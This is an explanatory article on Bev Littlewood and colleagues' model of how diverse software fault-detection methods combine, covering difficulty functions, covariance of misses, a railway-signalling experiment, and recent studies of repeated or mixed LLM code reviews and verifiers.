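# Bev Littlewood on combining different methods of finding software faults

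## What two imperfect checks catch together

Developers look for software faults by reading one another's code, running the program on test inputs, or using static analysis, which examines the code without running it. Each method misses some faults, so most projects use more than one, and someone has to decide how far to trust the combination. If each of two checks misses 30% of faults, do the two together miss 9%?

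The 9% comes from multiplying 30% by 30%, and the true figure can be higher or lower. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) worked out what this calculation omits in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. Bev Littlewood is a statistician who founded the Centre for Software Reliability at City University, London, in 1983 and ran it until 2003. According to the IEEE Computer Society's profile *Bev Littlewood*, he also sat on the UK Nuclear Safety Advisory Committee from 1990 to 2005, including during the controversy over the first software-based protection system for a British power reactor.

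Here, a fault is a defect in a program that makes it fail on some set of inputs. A check is any fault-finding procedure together with a stated amount of effort, such as one inspection or a batch of 100 tests.

### Versions that fail together

The model grew out of work on design diversity, a different defence against faults. It means running two or more differently built versions of a program, so that one can still work if another fails. Engineers took the idea from hardware, where they add spare components, and early advocates hoped that separately written versions would fail independently. Two independent versions that each fail once in a thousand uses would fail together only once in a million.

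In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and did not discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Six versions never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But more than one version failed on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight versions failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 130 tests with multiple failures.

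Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is mathematically correct but fails in borderline cases on a machine of limited precision. Knight and Leveson's data still suggest that extra versions are useful, and they did not conclude otherwise. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that groups of three versions, deciding by majority, were on average ten times as reliable as single versions. Independence would have given a much larger gain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and counted 429 shared failures among 48 versions, where independence predicts 115.

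Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programmers who never spoke to each other and had not learned from the same textbook could still write programs that fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. Eckhardt and Lee wrote θ(x) for the proportion of all the programmers who might do the job whose program would fail on input x. If one version fails on an input nobody has looked at, the input was probably a hard one, so the second version is more likely to fail on it too. They proved that the versions fail independently only if θ(x) is the same for practically every input.

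If we assume that programs fail independently, we can greatly underestimate how often they fail together. In a toy example from their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues consider five possible inputs and four possible programs, where a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail together about 0.003% of the time. The actual figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as much.

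Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, then dropped the assumption that both versions come from the same development method. Two methods can have different difficulty functions, so what one team finds hard the other may find easy. Deliberately choosing methods that differ in this way is called forced diversity. In principle it can produce versions that fail together less often than independence predicts, although the 2001 review found no way to justify counting on that in a real project.

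In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) applied both models to programs that large language models (LLMs) wrote for three programming-contest tasks. They found that these programs also share failures, so pairing two of them improves reliability less than it would if they failed independently. Pairing an LLM's program with a human's usually worked better, and for one task some of the mixed pairs were more reliable than they would have been with independent failures.

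### From difficult inputs to difficult faults

In 2000 Littlewood and colleagues applied the same argument to a single program, with two checks replacing the two versions and faults replacing the inputs. A check "fails" when it misses a fault, and some faults are harder to find than others.

Each fault that a program of some kind might contain has a number, i, and a probability, p(i), of being present in the program that the developers happen to write. Dividing p(i) by the sum of all the p's gives a weight, w(i), which is the probability that a fault picked at random is fault i.

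The difficulty function of check A, θA(i), is the probability that one application of A misses fault i. Suppose A is a run of 100 test inputs, drawn at random in the proportions of real use. If one input in 100 triggers a fault, the run misses it with probability 0.99 to the power 100, so θA is about 0.37. If only one input in 1,000 triggers another fault, θA for that fault is about 0.90. The two values differ even though the same testers work with the same diligence.

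The average miss rate of A is the weighted mean of its difficulty function:

E[θA] = Σ w(i) θA(i)

E[θA] is the probability that A misses a randomly chosen fault, which Littlewood and his colleagues call A's ineffectiveness. Their first result is that the expected number of faults remaining after A is E[θA] times the expected number present before. This follows because the expected number remaining is the sum of p(i)θA(i), and each p(i) is w(i) times the expected total. If programs of this kind contain 20 faults on average and A has an average miss rate of 30%, A will leave six on average.

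Now add a second check, B. For any one given fault, the authors assume that whether A misses it tells nothing about whether B does, so both miss fault i with probability θA(i)θB(i). This is conditional independence. It's easy to slide from here to the 9%, and the slide is a mistake, because nobody who is deciding how far to trust a program knows which faults are left in it. What matters is a fault picked at random, and the chance that both checks miss such a fault is the average of the products:

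P(both miss) = Σ w(i) θA(i) θB(i) = E[θAθB]

The 9% is the product of the averages, E[θA]E[θB]. Unconditional independence means that the two quantities are equal, and in general they are not. The covariance of the difficulty functions measures the gap. Its definition is

Cov(θA, θB) = E[(θA − E[θA])(θB − E[θB])]

and multiplying out the brackets gives E[θAθB] − E[θA]E[θB]. Hence

P(both miss) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

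If the faults that are hard for A tend also to be hard for B, the covariance is positive and the two checks together miss more than the multiplication suggests. If each check tends to be good where the other is bad, the covariance is negative and they miss less. Dividing the equation by E[θA] shows the same thing from the position of someone about to start the second check:

P(B misses, given that A missed) = E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) / E[θA]

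Method B's miss rate on the faults that method A missed differs from its ordinary miss rate, because those faults are the ones that were hard for A to find.

### The same check twice

Suppose the team skips B and applies A a second time, with fresh test inputs or a fresh inspector of the same kind. Write AA for this, and AB for one application of each check. Both difficulty functions are now θA, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so

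P(both miss) = E[θA]² + Var(θA)

A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if every fault is equally hard for A to find, which Littlewood and his coauthors think is true of no real procedure. If difficulty varies, the variance is positive, and assuming independence overestimates how likely a repeated check is to find a fault.

Even if two passes of a check were independent, the second would find fewer faults because the first had already found most of them. With a 30% miss rate, two independent passes would find 91% of faults. Varying difficulty pushes the total below 91%. The extreme case is a static analysis tool that always catches certain faults and never catches the rest, so its difficulty function is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. If it misses 30% of faults on the first run, it will miss the same 30% on every later run.

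### A worked example

Suppose a program has 1,000 faults, 500 each of two kinds. Check A misses 10% of the first kind and 50% of the second, while check B misses 50% of the first and 10% of the second. Either check alone would be expected to miss 300 faults, an average miss rate of 30%, so a manager who compared only their averages would see no difference.

| Checks applied | First kind left | Second kind left | Total left |
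|---|---|---|---|
| A once | 50 | 250 | 300 (30%) |
| AA | 5 | 125 | 130 (13%) |
| AB | 25 | 25 | 50 (5%) |
| Any two checks, if independent | | | 90 (9%) |

After one application of A, five out of six surviving faults are of the second kind, which A misses half the time. A second application of A therefore misses 43% of the surviving faults, up from 30% the first time. Applying B instead misses only 17% of them, because most are easy for B to find.

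The formula gives the same results as counting. Each difficulty function is 0.2 above its mean for one kind of fault and 0.2 below it for the other, so the variance of θA is 0.04, and 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. For AB, the deviations always have opposite signs, so the covariance is −0.04, and 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05.

B helps here because of which faults it misses, not simply because it is a different method. If B were a completely different technique but missed 10% of the first kind and 50% of the second, as A does, AB would leave 13%, the same as AA. Knowing which two methods are used also isn't enough to predict the sign of the covariance. The covariance for code checking and testing, estimated from a railway-signalling experiment, was slightly positive for one program and negative for another.

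If two checks each miss 30% of faults, together they could miss anywhere from 0% to 30%. They miss 30% if both always miss the same faults, and none if each catches everything the other misses. Without evidence about how much the missed faults overlap, there is no particular reason to pick 9%, the figure given by multiplying the two rates.

### What the model takes for granted

Littlewood and colleagues treat a fault as the set of inputs that stop failing when a program change removes it. They assume that each input has at most one fault, which simplifies the calculations. In a real program, two defects can affect the same output, so that repairing only one leaves it wrong. It's then unclear which inputs belong to which fault.

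The results so far are about how many faults are found. To show that the program also becomes more reliable, the authors make the optimistic assumption that developers remove every fault they detect, and the formulas have no term for a repair that introduces a new fault. In the 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues observe that most models of improving reliability assume perfect fixes, and that there is no upper bound on the harm a bad fix can do.

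The model does not include false alarms. An inspector who marked every line of a program as faulty would have a difficulty function of zero everywhere, which is a perfect score, but would tell the developers nothing about where the faults are. A comparison of real checks has to account separately for the time people spend on false alarms.

The remaining assumption, that the two checks are conditionally independent for each fault, is the one a team can most easily break without noticing. It allows for shared blind spots. If an obscure passage in the specification hides a fault from both inspectors and testers, that fault has a high θ for both checks, and the covariance accounts for it. The assumption fails when one check influences the other. Testers who have seen the inspectors' report may test the parts that the inspectors passed less thoroughly, which makes them more likely to miss a given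 fault if the inspectors missed it. Earlier fieldwork at railway-signalling contractors had found that the methods, as practised there, were not independent, which was one reason for moving to a laboratory. When checks influence each other, the chance of a joint miss includes a further term, which is the average over all faults of the true chance that both miss fault i minus the product θA(i)θB(i). A team that measures each check in isolation and then computes the covariance will leave out this term.

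## Measuring each check and the overlap of their misses

To use the model, a team has to estimate how often each check misses each fault. It can do this with a set of known faults and many separate attempts to find them:

1. Collect the faults, for instance by planting them in a program.
2. Have many people apply check A, each working alone, and have other people apply check B. For an automated check, make many runs.
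3. For each fault i, record the share of A's attempts that missed it, which estimates θA(i), and the share of B's attempts that missed it, which estimates θB(i).
4. Average each set of shares over the faults to get the average miss rates, E[θA] and E[θB].
5. Average the squares of A's shares to estimate what AA would leave, the squares of B's shares for BB, and the products θA(i)θB(i) for AB.
6. Subtract E[θA]E[θB] from the AB figure to get the covariance.

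All these averages use the weights w(i). With eight planted faults and no reason to treat any as more typical than the rest, each has a weight of 1/8.

A company's own records of the faults it found can't replace this procedure. Shryane, a psychologist and one of the model's four authors, analysed such records in his doctoral thesis, *Human Error in the Design of a Safety-Critical System* (2003). They came from firms that write the data for Solid State Interlocking, a computer system that controls railway signals and points. For one signalling scheme, three rounds of code checking found 92, 5 and 2 faults, and a fourth found none. Testing then found ten more. The falling counts from code checking appear to fit the diminishing returns the model predicts for a repeated check, but they can't be used to calculate miss rates. Engineers fix the faults they find, so the testers never had a chance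 at those the checkers caught, and nobody knows how many faults there were at the start.

### The railway-signalling experiment

The researchers therefore turned to a laboratory experiment. According to Littlewood and colleagues, they recruited 88 computer science students, taught them all the principles of railway signalling, then trained half in code checking and half in functional testing, which means trying out what the program does. Shryane's thesis evidently describes the same experiment, but lists the participants as science students from four universities and two sixth-form colleges.

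The code checkers read the rules that decide when a train's route may be set, when points may move and when a signal may turn green, and compared them with a plan of the track. The testers saw the same plan but not the code. They clicked on a simulated control panel, for example to put a train on a section of track and see whether the points under it would still move. Everyone worked on two programs, with 30 minutes for one and 40 for the other. Shryane set these limits at about three quarters of the time earlier participants had needed to find their last fault, so that people would not find nearly every fault.

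Each program contained eight faults taken from those found in the fieldwork, and either method could in principle detect all of them. But some faults are harder to find by testing and others by checking the code. If the program wrongly allows two conflicting routes at once, a tester only has to try setting both, whereas a code checker has to work out which routes conflict, how the points lie for each, and how the code labels the direction of travel. When a rule for one route includes an irrelevant piece of track, a code checker can see it on the page, while a tester may have to try every section of the layout to notice any effect.

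Littlewood and his coauthors kept 27 checkers and 36 testers for their analysis. The table gives the percentage of each group that missed each fault. The last column is the product of the two rates, which estimates the chance that one checker and one tester would both miss the fault.

| Fault | Missed in checking (A) | Missed in testing (B) | Missed by both (A × B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Program 1** | | | |
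| F11 | 77.8% | 41.7% | 32.4% |
| F12 | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.0% |
| F13 | 25.9% | 55.6% | 14.4% |
| F14 | 48.1% | 47.2% | 22.7% |
| F15 | 77.8% | 19.4% | 15.1% |
| F16 | 37.0% | 72.2% | 26.7% |
| F17 | 18.5% | 36.1% | 6.7% |
| F18 | 44.4% | 91.7% | 40.7% |
| **Program 2** | | | |
| F21 | 22.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| F22 | 81.5% | 27.8% | 22.6% |
| F23 | 59.3% | 50.0% | 29.6% |
| F24 | 14.8% | 94.4% | 14.0% |
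| F25 | 44.4% | 27.8% | 12.3% |
| F26 | 29.6% | 77.8% | 23.0% |
| F27 | 22.2% | 80.6% | 17.9% |
| F28 | 77.8% | 27.8% | 21.6% |

The eight entries for Program 2 in the last column add up to about 143%, so their average is 17.9%, the share of faults that AB would leave. The average miss rates are 44.0% for checking and 49.3% for testing, and their product is 21.7%. The covariance is the share AB would leave minus this product, or 0.179 − 0.217 = −0.038. Much of it comes from faults like F24, which 85% of checkers found and 94% of testers missed.

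The same steps give the other results:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate, checking (A) | 41.2% | 44.0% | 42.6% |
| Average miss rate, testing (B) | 47.2% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| Covariance | +0.004 | −0.038 | −0.017 |
| AA leaves | 23.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| BB leaves | 28.2% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| AB leaves | 19.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |
| AB would leave, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% | 20.6% |

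Checking and testing together (AB) leave the fewest faults in every column, even though testing is the weaker method on average. In Program 2 the negative covariance explains this. In Program 1 the covariance is slightly positive, so the combination does a little worse than independence predicts, but it still leaves fewer faults than two rounds of checking.

This is because the misses of two rounds of checking overlap far more than those of checking and testing. For AA, the product of the averages is 0.170, and the variance of θA adds 0.065, which makes 0.235. For AB, the product of the averages is higher, 0.195, because testing misses more faults, but the covariance adds only 0.004. Replacing the second checker with a tester therefore raises the product of the averages by 0.025 but lowers the added overlap by 0.061. A second method is worth using, even if the covariance is positive, when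 the covariance is below the first method's variance by enough to make up for any difference in average quality.

Littlewood and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these numbers, and they warn that the figures may have too many digits if taken as estimates for a wider population. With 27 checkers, the standard error for a fault that half of them miss is about 10 percentage points. The small number of faults is a bigger problem. Leaving out F12, which was easy for both groups, changes Program 1's covariance from +0.004 to −0.018, while Program 2's stays negative whichever single fault we drop. Eight faults per program are too few to tell whether the programs really differ. If they do, a team should measure each kind of program separately.

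The AA and BB figures are also slightly too high. Squaring the share of checkers who missed a fault pairs some checkers with themselves, and a person always misses the same faults as himself. If we allow only pairs of different people, the pooled AA figure falls from 24.4% to 23.7% and BB from 30.6% to 30.1%, but AB is still ahead.

The exclusions affect the result more. Littlewood and colleagues left out 25 of the 88 participants and considered the reasons beyond the scope of their paper. In his thesis, Shryane left out only three, formed every possible pair from the remaining 85, and counted the faults that at least one member had found. Pairs of checkers found 80%, pairs of testers 71%, and mixed pairs 82%. The mixed pairs' lead over two checkers is about two percentage points, compared with more than five in the smaller sample. This lead was not statistically significant, even though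 he treated 3,570 overlapping pairs as separate observations, which makes significance easier to reach.

No tester in these pairs actually took over a program from a checker, so the experiment could not show whether one check would influence the other in practice. The agreement between the pairs and the formula isn't evidence for conditional independence either, because pairing every checker with every tester automatically gives the average of the products.

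The choice of faults could have biased the covariance in either direction. Shryane left out kinds of fault that only one method can detect, such as duplicated code that a reader would notice but that does not change what the railway does in a test. Including them would probably have made the two methods look more complementary. But the planted faults were also drawn from faults that engineers had already found. Such a collection is unlikely to contain faults that both methods miss, and including those would have raised the covariance.

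The miss rates come from students who had brief training and at most 40 minutes. Experienced signalling engineers would presumably miss fewer faults, but we can't tell from this experiment whether their misses would overlap more or less.

### Finding faults and preventing failures

So far every fault has counted equally. But users care about how often the program fails, and one fault can cause a thousand times as many failures as another. To account for this, Littlewood and colleagues keep the difficulty functions but change the weight given to each fault.

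Let q(i) be the probability that fault i is present and that a randomly chosen use of the program triggers it. Since the model allows at most one fault per input, the sum of all the q's is the probability that the program fails on a random use. Dividing q(i) by that sum gives a new weight, v(i), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure comes from fault i. Write Ev for an average that uses these weights. If developers correctly repair every fault that A finds, then

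P(failure after A) = Ev[θA] × P(failure before A)

This is the paper's Result 4. It holds because fault i can cause a failure after A only if A missed it, so its contribution shrinks from q(i) to q(i)θA(i). Results 5 and 6 extend it to two checks:

P(failure after AA) = (Ev[θA]² + Varv(θA)) × P(failure before)

P(failure after AB) = (Ev[θA]Ev[θB] + Covv(θA, θB)) × P(failure before)

The variance and covariance now use the weights v(i) too. The conclusions about independence are the same as for fault counts.

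The covariance can even have a different sign under the two measures. If F21 and F23 had caused all of Program 2's failures, half each, the covariance would be +0.039 instead of −0.038, because F21 is fairly easy for both groups and F23 is fairly hard for both. To assess reliability, a team therefore has to measure how often each fault causes a failure as well as how often each check misses it. Littlewood and colleagues had no failure frequencies for the railway faults, so all their figures from the experiment are about fault counts.

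The measures can differ widely. Suppose a program has ten faults. One causes a failure once in 1,000 uses, and each of the other nine once in a million. Code checking finds all nine rare faults and misses the common one. The alternative is operational testing, which runs the program on inputs drawn at random in the proportions of real use.

| Check | Expected faults found | Failures per million uses afterwards |
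|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,009 |
| Code checking | 9 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 operational tests | 0.64 | 377 |
| 5,000 operational tests | 1.04 | 16 |

Code checking removes 90% of the faults but less than 1% of the failures. A run of 5,000 operational tests finds about one fault on average, nearly always the one that causes the most failures. Like the run of 100 random tests described earlier, operational testing most easily finds the faults that cause failures most often.

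In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998), Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues compared operational testing with what they call debug testing, in which testers look for inputs they think are likely to fail. They describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and fixing faults that hardly ever cause failures in use. The testing would look successful if judged by the number of faults found, but the program would become almost no more reliable.

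They also show that debug testing can be the better choice. In one of their examples, a program has 20 faults. One causes a failure once in 1,000 uses and the other 19 each cause a failure once in 10,000 uses, so the program fails 0.29% of the time. The debug testers are good at finding the common fault and very poor at finding the others. After 400 tests, operational testing is somewhat more likely to have produced at least one failure (69% against 64%), but debug testing leaves the more reliable program, with a failure rate of 0.226% against 0.250%. The two methods are level at about 1,300 tests. After 10,000, operational testing has reduced the rate to 0.07%, while debug testing is still at 0.19% because it has found almost none of the rarer faults. So which method is better can depend on how many tests the team can run.

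Operational testing also depends on knowing how people will use the program. If the tests neglect a kind of use that turns out to be common, the faults that matter there will be hard to find. And when a program already fails very rarely, random tests have little chance of hitting any of its remaining faults. Frankl and colleagues point out that only debug testing then offers much hope of further improvement, although it can't show that the program has improved.

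Another advantage of the failure rate over a fault count is that it doesn't depend on how people divide up their repairs. Frankl and colleagues note that two debugging teams given the same program might make different changes and so identify different sets of faults. One team could record as a single repair what the other records as three, but the program would fail equally often either way.

Neither measure reflects how much harm a failure does. In a signalling program, one fault may let a train into the path of another train, while a second may only hold a train at a red light needlessly. Shryane planted equal numbers of safety faults and faults that only restricted traffic. Checkers missed 47% of the safety faults and 32% of the others, while testers missed 29% of the safety faults and 70% of the others. Code checking found more faults overall, but testing was better at finding the dangerous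 ones.

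## Choosing between repeating a check and adding a different one

A team with time for two rounds of checking can apply method A twice, method B twice, or each of them once. Littlewood and colleagues found that applying each once is always the best choice if applying A twice is as effective as applying B twice. They call this condition indifference, because a team choosing only between repeating A and repeating B would have no reason to prefer either.

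The proof is short. AA leaves E[θA²] of the faults, BB leaves E[θB²], and AB leaves E[θAθB]. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products, limits the last of these:

E[θAθB] ≤ √(E[θA²] E[θB²])

If AA and BB leave the same share of faults, the right-hand side equals that share, so AB can't leave more. AB leaves less unless A and B miss every fault at the same rate. The team can use this result (Result 7) without knowing the covariance or which faults each check tends to miss.

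The result holds for both the number of faults and the failure rate, but the team has to use the measure it cares about when judging whether it is indifferent between the two checks.

Suppose AA and BB are not equally effective. The average of (θA − θB)² still can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives

E[θAθB] = ½(E[θA²] + E[θB²]) − ½E[(θA − θB)²]

AB therefore never leaves more than the average of what AA and BB leave, so it is never worse than the worse of the two. Littlewood and colleagues mention this only for negative covariance, but the equation holds for any covariance. A team that can't tell which check is better can at least avoid the worst choice by using both.

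Littlewood and his coauthors measure diversity by E[(θA − θB)²], the squared distance between the two difficulty functions. In Program 2 of the railway experiment, applying the same method twice (AA or BB) leaves 29% of faults on average. Applying one of each (AB) leaves 18%, and the 11-point difference is half the squared distance. In Program 1 the difference is only 6 points, from 26% to 20%.

Result 9 follows from the same equation. If AA, BB and CC are all equally effective and there is time for only two checks, the team should choose the pair whose difficulty functions are farthest apart. Without equal effectiveness this rule can fail, because a useless check's difficulty function is very far from a good one's. For example, suppose A misses 10% of every kind of fault, B misses 20%, and C misses everything. C is much farther from A than B is, but AC leaves 10% of the faults and AB leaves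 2%.

Result 8 covers any number of checks. Under suitable indifference, the best plan is to spread the applications as evenly as possible. With five applications of three checks, AABCC beats AAABC. The indifference required is that swapping the checks' roles makes no difference, so that AAABC and ABCCC, for example, are equally effective. The average of what those two leave exceeds what AABCC leaves by

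½E[θAθBθC(θA − θC)²]

which can't be negative. Littlewood and Miller's 1989 paper on program versions contains the general proof.

All these results assume that the checks don't influence each other. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, dropped the corresponding assumption for program versions. They point out that deliberately making two developments depend on each other in a "negative" way can improve reliability. For checks, this might mean sending the second inspector to the parts of the code that the first read least carefully.

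### Choosing how much of each check to compare

Whether two checks are equally effective depends on how much of each we count as one application. Littlewood and colleagues suggest choosing a unit of effort for each check, such as a number of test cases for one and a number of hours from an analyst of a given skill for the other, so that the team has no preference between one unit of either. If two units of one check were then as effective as two of the other, and likewise for three and so on, the team would only have to set the units once.

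They apply this to the railway data, where testers missed more faults on average than code checkers. Giving the testers more time could make the two average miss rates equal, and the authors write that this would guarantee that AB beats both AA and BB. But equal averages are not enough. Suppose a program can have two faults, both equally common:

| Checks applied | First fault missed | Second fault missed | Average |
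|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| AA | 16% | 36% | 26% |
| AB | 4% | 54% | 29% |
| BB | 1% | 81% | 41% |

Repeating a check can be more useful than adding a different one, even when both miss the same share of faults. In an example with two faults, methods A and B each miss half of the faults on average. Both find the second fault less often than the first, but B hardly ever finds it. After A has been applied once, applying it again is therefore more useful than applying B.

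When the averages are equal, AB is best only if the covariance is smaller than both variances. Here the covariance is 0.04 and the variance of θA is 0.01, so AB is not best. A covariance of zero or less would be enough, as long as some faults are harder than others for each check to find. In their closing discussion, Littlewood and colleagues give a safer condition, that the two checks should be as effective as each other both when applied once and when applied twice. Result 7 requires only that they be equally effective when applied twice.

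We can estimate how much this matters for the railway data by assuming that extra testing time works like extra random tests, so that t times as much testing turns a miss rate of θ into θ^t. Testers would then need about 23% more time to match the checkers' average miss rate, but about 34% more for BB to leave as few faults as AA. With 34% more testing, AA and BB would each leave 24% of the faults, and AB would leave about 15%. Real testers may not improve in this way, but the gap between AB and the other two is large.

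Equally effective units can have very different prices. If a unit of B costs three times as much as a unit of A, AB is better and cheaper than BB but costs twice as much as AA. The team can't use Result 7 to decide whether the improvement over AA is worth the extra money.

### Predicting the best choice for a new program

A team choosing checks for a new program would like to know how well those checks will find its faults. Records of individual faults from earlier projects are of limited use because the same fault may never recur, but kinds of fault do. Littlewood and colleagues therefore propose measuring how often each check misses each kind, then estimating the mix of kinds in the new program.

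In the railway experiment, some of the code used labels for the directions in which trains may cross a section of track. Engineers work these labels out from the track plan and often get them wrong. Four of the 16 planted faults involved such labels (class S) and twelve did not (class N). Code checkers missed 70.4% of class S and 33.3% of class N, while testers missed 29.2% of class S and 54.6% of class N.

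For a new program with half its faults in each class, Littlewood and colleagues calculate that two rounds of testing (BB) would leave 19.2% of the faults, and one round of each method (AB) would leave 19.4%. Repeating testing would be slightly better, even though the covariance between the methods is negative. However, these figures treat all faults in a class as equally hard to find. Littlewood and colleagues explain that ignoring the variance within each class makes repeated checks look better than they are.

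The fault-by-fault data let us put it back. For each class, BB leaves the square of the testers' average miss rate plus the variance of their miss rates within the class. In class N the square is 29.8%, but the miss rates for individual faults range from 8% to 94%, and their variance adds almost 8 points. For AB, we add the covariance within the class instead. The prediction for the new program is then the average of the two classes:

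| | AA leaves | BB leaves | AB leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Using class averages only** | | | |
| Class S | 49.5% | 8.5% | 20.5% |
| Class N | 11.1% | 29.8% | 18.2% |
| Half of each | 30.3% | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| **Including variation within classes** | | | |
| Class S | 51.8% | 9.1% | 20.6% |
| Class N | 15.3% | 37.7% | 18.3% |
| Half of each | 33.5% | 23.4% | 19.5% |

With the variation included, AB does better by about four points. This assumes that faults within each class vary as much in the new program as they did in the experiment. The figures for class S are based on only four faults.

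The best choice still depends on the mix of faults. On the corrected figures, AB is best if class S makes up between about 9% and 63% of the faults. Below that range, two rounds of code checking are better, and above it, two rounds of testing are.

The AB prediction hardly changes because the covariance within each class is close to zero, which surprised Littlewood and colleagues. If a team can find classes with this property, it can predict AB from the class averages alone, but those averages always make AA and BB look more effective than they are. The team can then trust a prediction that AB is better than repetition, but not a prediction that repetition is slightly better.

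### Repeating a check many times

If a team applies the same check k times, the expected share of faults left is E[θ^k]. In the earlier example, where A misses 10% of one kind of fault and 50% of another, the shares left after one, two, three and four passes are 30%, 13%, 6.3% and 3.1%. If the passes were independent, they would be 30%, 9%, 2.7% and 0.8%. After two passes, nearly all the remaining faults are of the harder kind, so each further pass finds only about half of them.

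Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, applies the same mathematics to a system that asks an LLM several times whether an answer is right and returns it only if the LLM accepts it every time. The chance that the LLM accepts a particular wrong answer corresponds to θ. In Han's main example, half of the answers are wrong before checking, the LLM accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five passes, 4.7% of the returned answers are wrong, compared with 0.24% if the passes were independent. After ten, the figures are 1.8% and 0.0006%.

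More passes can't remove errors that the LLM never catches. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are wrong, and the LLM accepts the same 5 wrong answers on every pass. Even if repeated passes remove the other 45 and keep every right answer, 5 of the remaining 55 answers, or 9%, will be wrong.

False rejections can make extra passes harmful. In another of Han's examples, the LLM also rejects a third of right answers on average. The share of returned answers that are right rises from 69% after one pass to 79% after five, but falls to 62% after twenty. By then most right answers have failed at least one pass, while the wrong answers that the LLM is least likely to reject remain. Han considers this version of the model appropriate when the system can't generate a new answer after a rejection.

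All these figures come from theory and simulation, since Han had not yet tested the model on real LLM verdicts. Two verdicts on each of a large set of wrong answers would be enough to estimate the correlation. Estimating the limit is much harder because, with five verdicts per answer, errors that the LLM always accepts look almost the same as errors it accepts 97% of the time.

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) reports repeated LLM reviews of 110 short Python solutions that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. One review flagged 10.7% of the solutions on average, and eight reviews together flagged 30.0%. If the reviews had been independent, eight would have flagged about 60%. The eighth review flagged fewer than 3% of the faulty solutions that the other seven had missed.

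The eight readings also flagged 16.0% of a sample of correct solutions. When Dong pooled 20 readings from three models, the pool flagged 48.2% of the faulty solutions and 36.0% of the correct ones. These two results are not a fair comparison of repetition with diversity, because the pool had more readings and raised more false alarms.

Of the 110 faulty solutions, 57 went undetected in all 20 readings. Two LLM raters judged that for 44 of these, the specification did not determine the correct output. A different reviewer working from the same specification may not help much with such faults, and clarifying the specification would probably help more.

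Even the first repetition of some checks adds very little. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, had LLMs scan the same JavaScript code for security holes five times. Claude made 158 distinct findings that matched those of the security company Snyk's static analysis tool, and 134 of them appeared in all five scans.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tests AA, BB and AB more directly, using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer, and the mixed pair's lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was only about four percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of using a different model from that of using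 a better one.

The mixed pair would have found about 64% if the two reviews had been independent. The covariance was therefore positive, as in Program 1 of the railway experiment, but the mixed pair again found the most. Adding a review by a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the total by only 1.3 points. The results varied a good deal between runs. In other pairings of the same reviews, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7%, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Song used an automatic matching program to decide whether a review had found a planted error, and nobody had checked the program's accuracy by hand.

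### Adding costs

A team deciding whether to run another check has to compare its cost with what it saves. *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) builds on Littlewood and colleagues' difficulty functions to make this comparison. Wagner makes the probability of missing a fault depend on the effort spent, and adds the costs of setting up a check, carrying it out and repairing the faults it finds. The saving from finding a fault is the later cost of repairing it and of the harm it would do, multiplied by the probability that it would cause a failure in use.

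If s(i) is the expected saving from finding fault i, r(i) the cost of repairing it now, and the sum runs over the faults in the program, the net value of applying B after A is

Σ θA(i)(1 − θB(i))(s(i) − r(i)) − cost of setting up and running B

The factor θA(i)(1 − θB(i)) is the probability that A misses fault i and B finds it. An expensive second check can therefore be worthwhile if it finds a few costly faults that the first usually misses, even if it finds fewer faults than a cheap repeat. To compare B with repeating A, the team can replace θB with θA and B's costs with A's.

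Overlap between checks can greatly reduce the value of adding a second one. In *Software Quality Economics for Combining Defect-Detection Techniques*, Wagner combined the pooled railway data with invented costs. Testing alone would have saved 5,000 units of money, but testing after code checking saved about 2,300, because the checkers had already found more than half of the faults that testing would find.

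Since few companies can measure every miss rate, Wagner also offers a simplified model that uses types of fault, much like the classes above. It assumes the miss rate for each type falls in a straight line as effort increases. This leaves out diminishing returns within a type, so the model can overstate the benefit of doing more of the same check.

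## Judging a claim that several checks were passed

How confident we can be in a program that has passed a set of checks depends both on how many faults those checks remove and on how likely the program was to be faulty beforehand.

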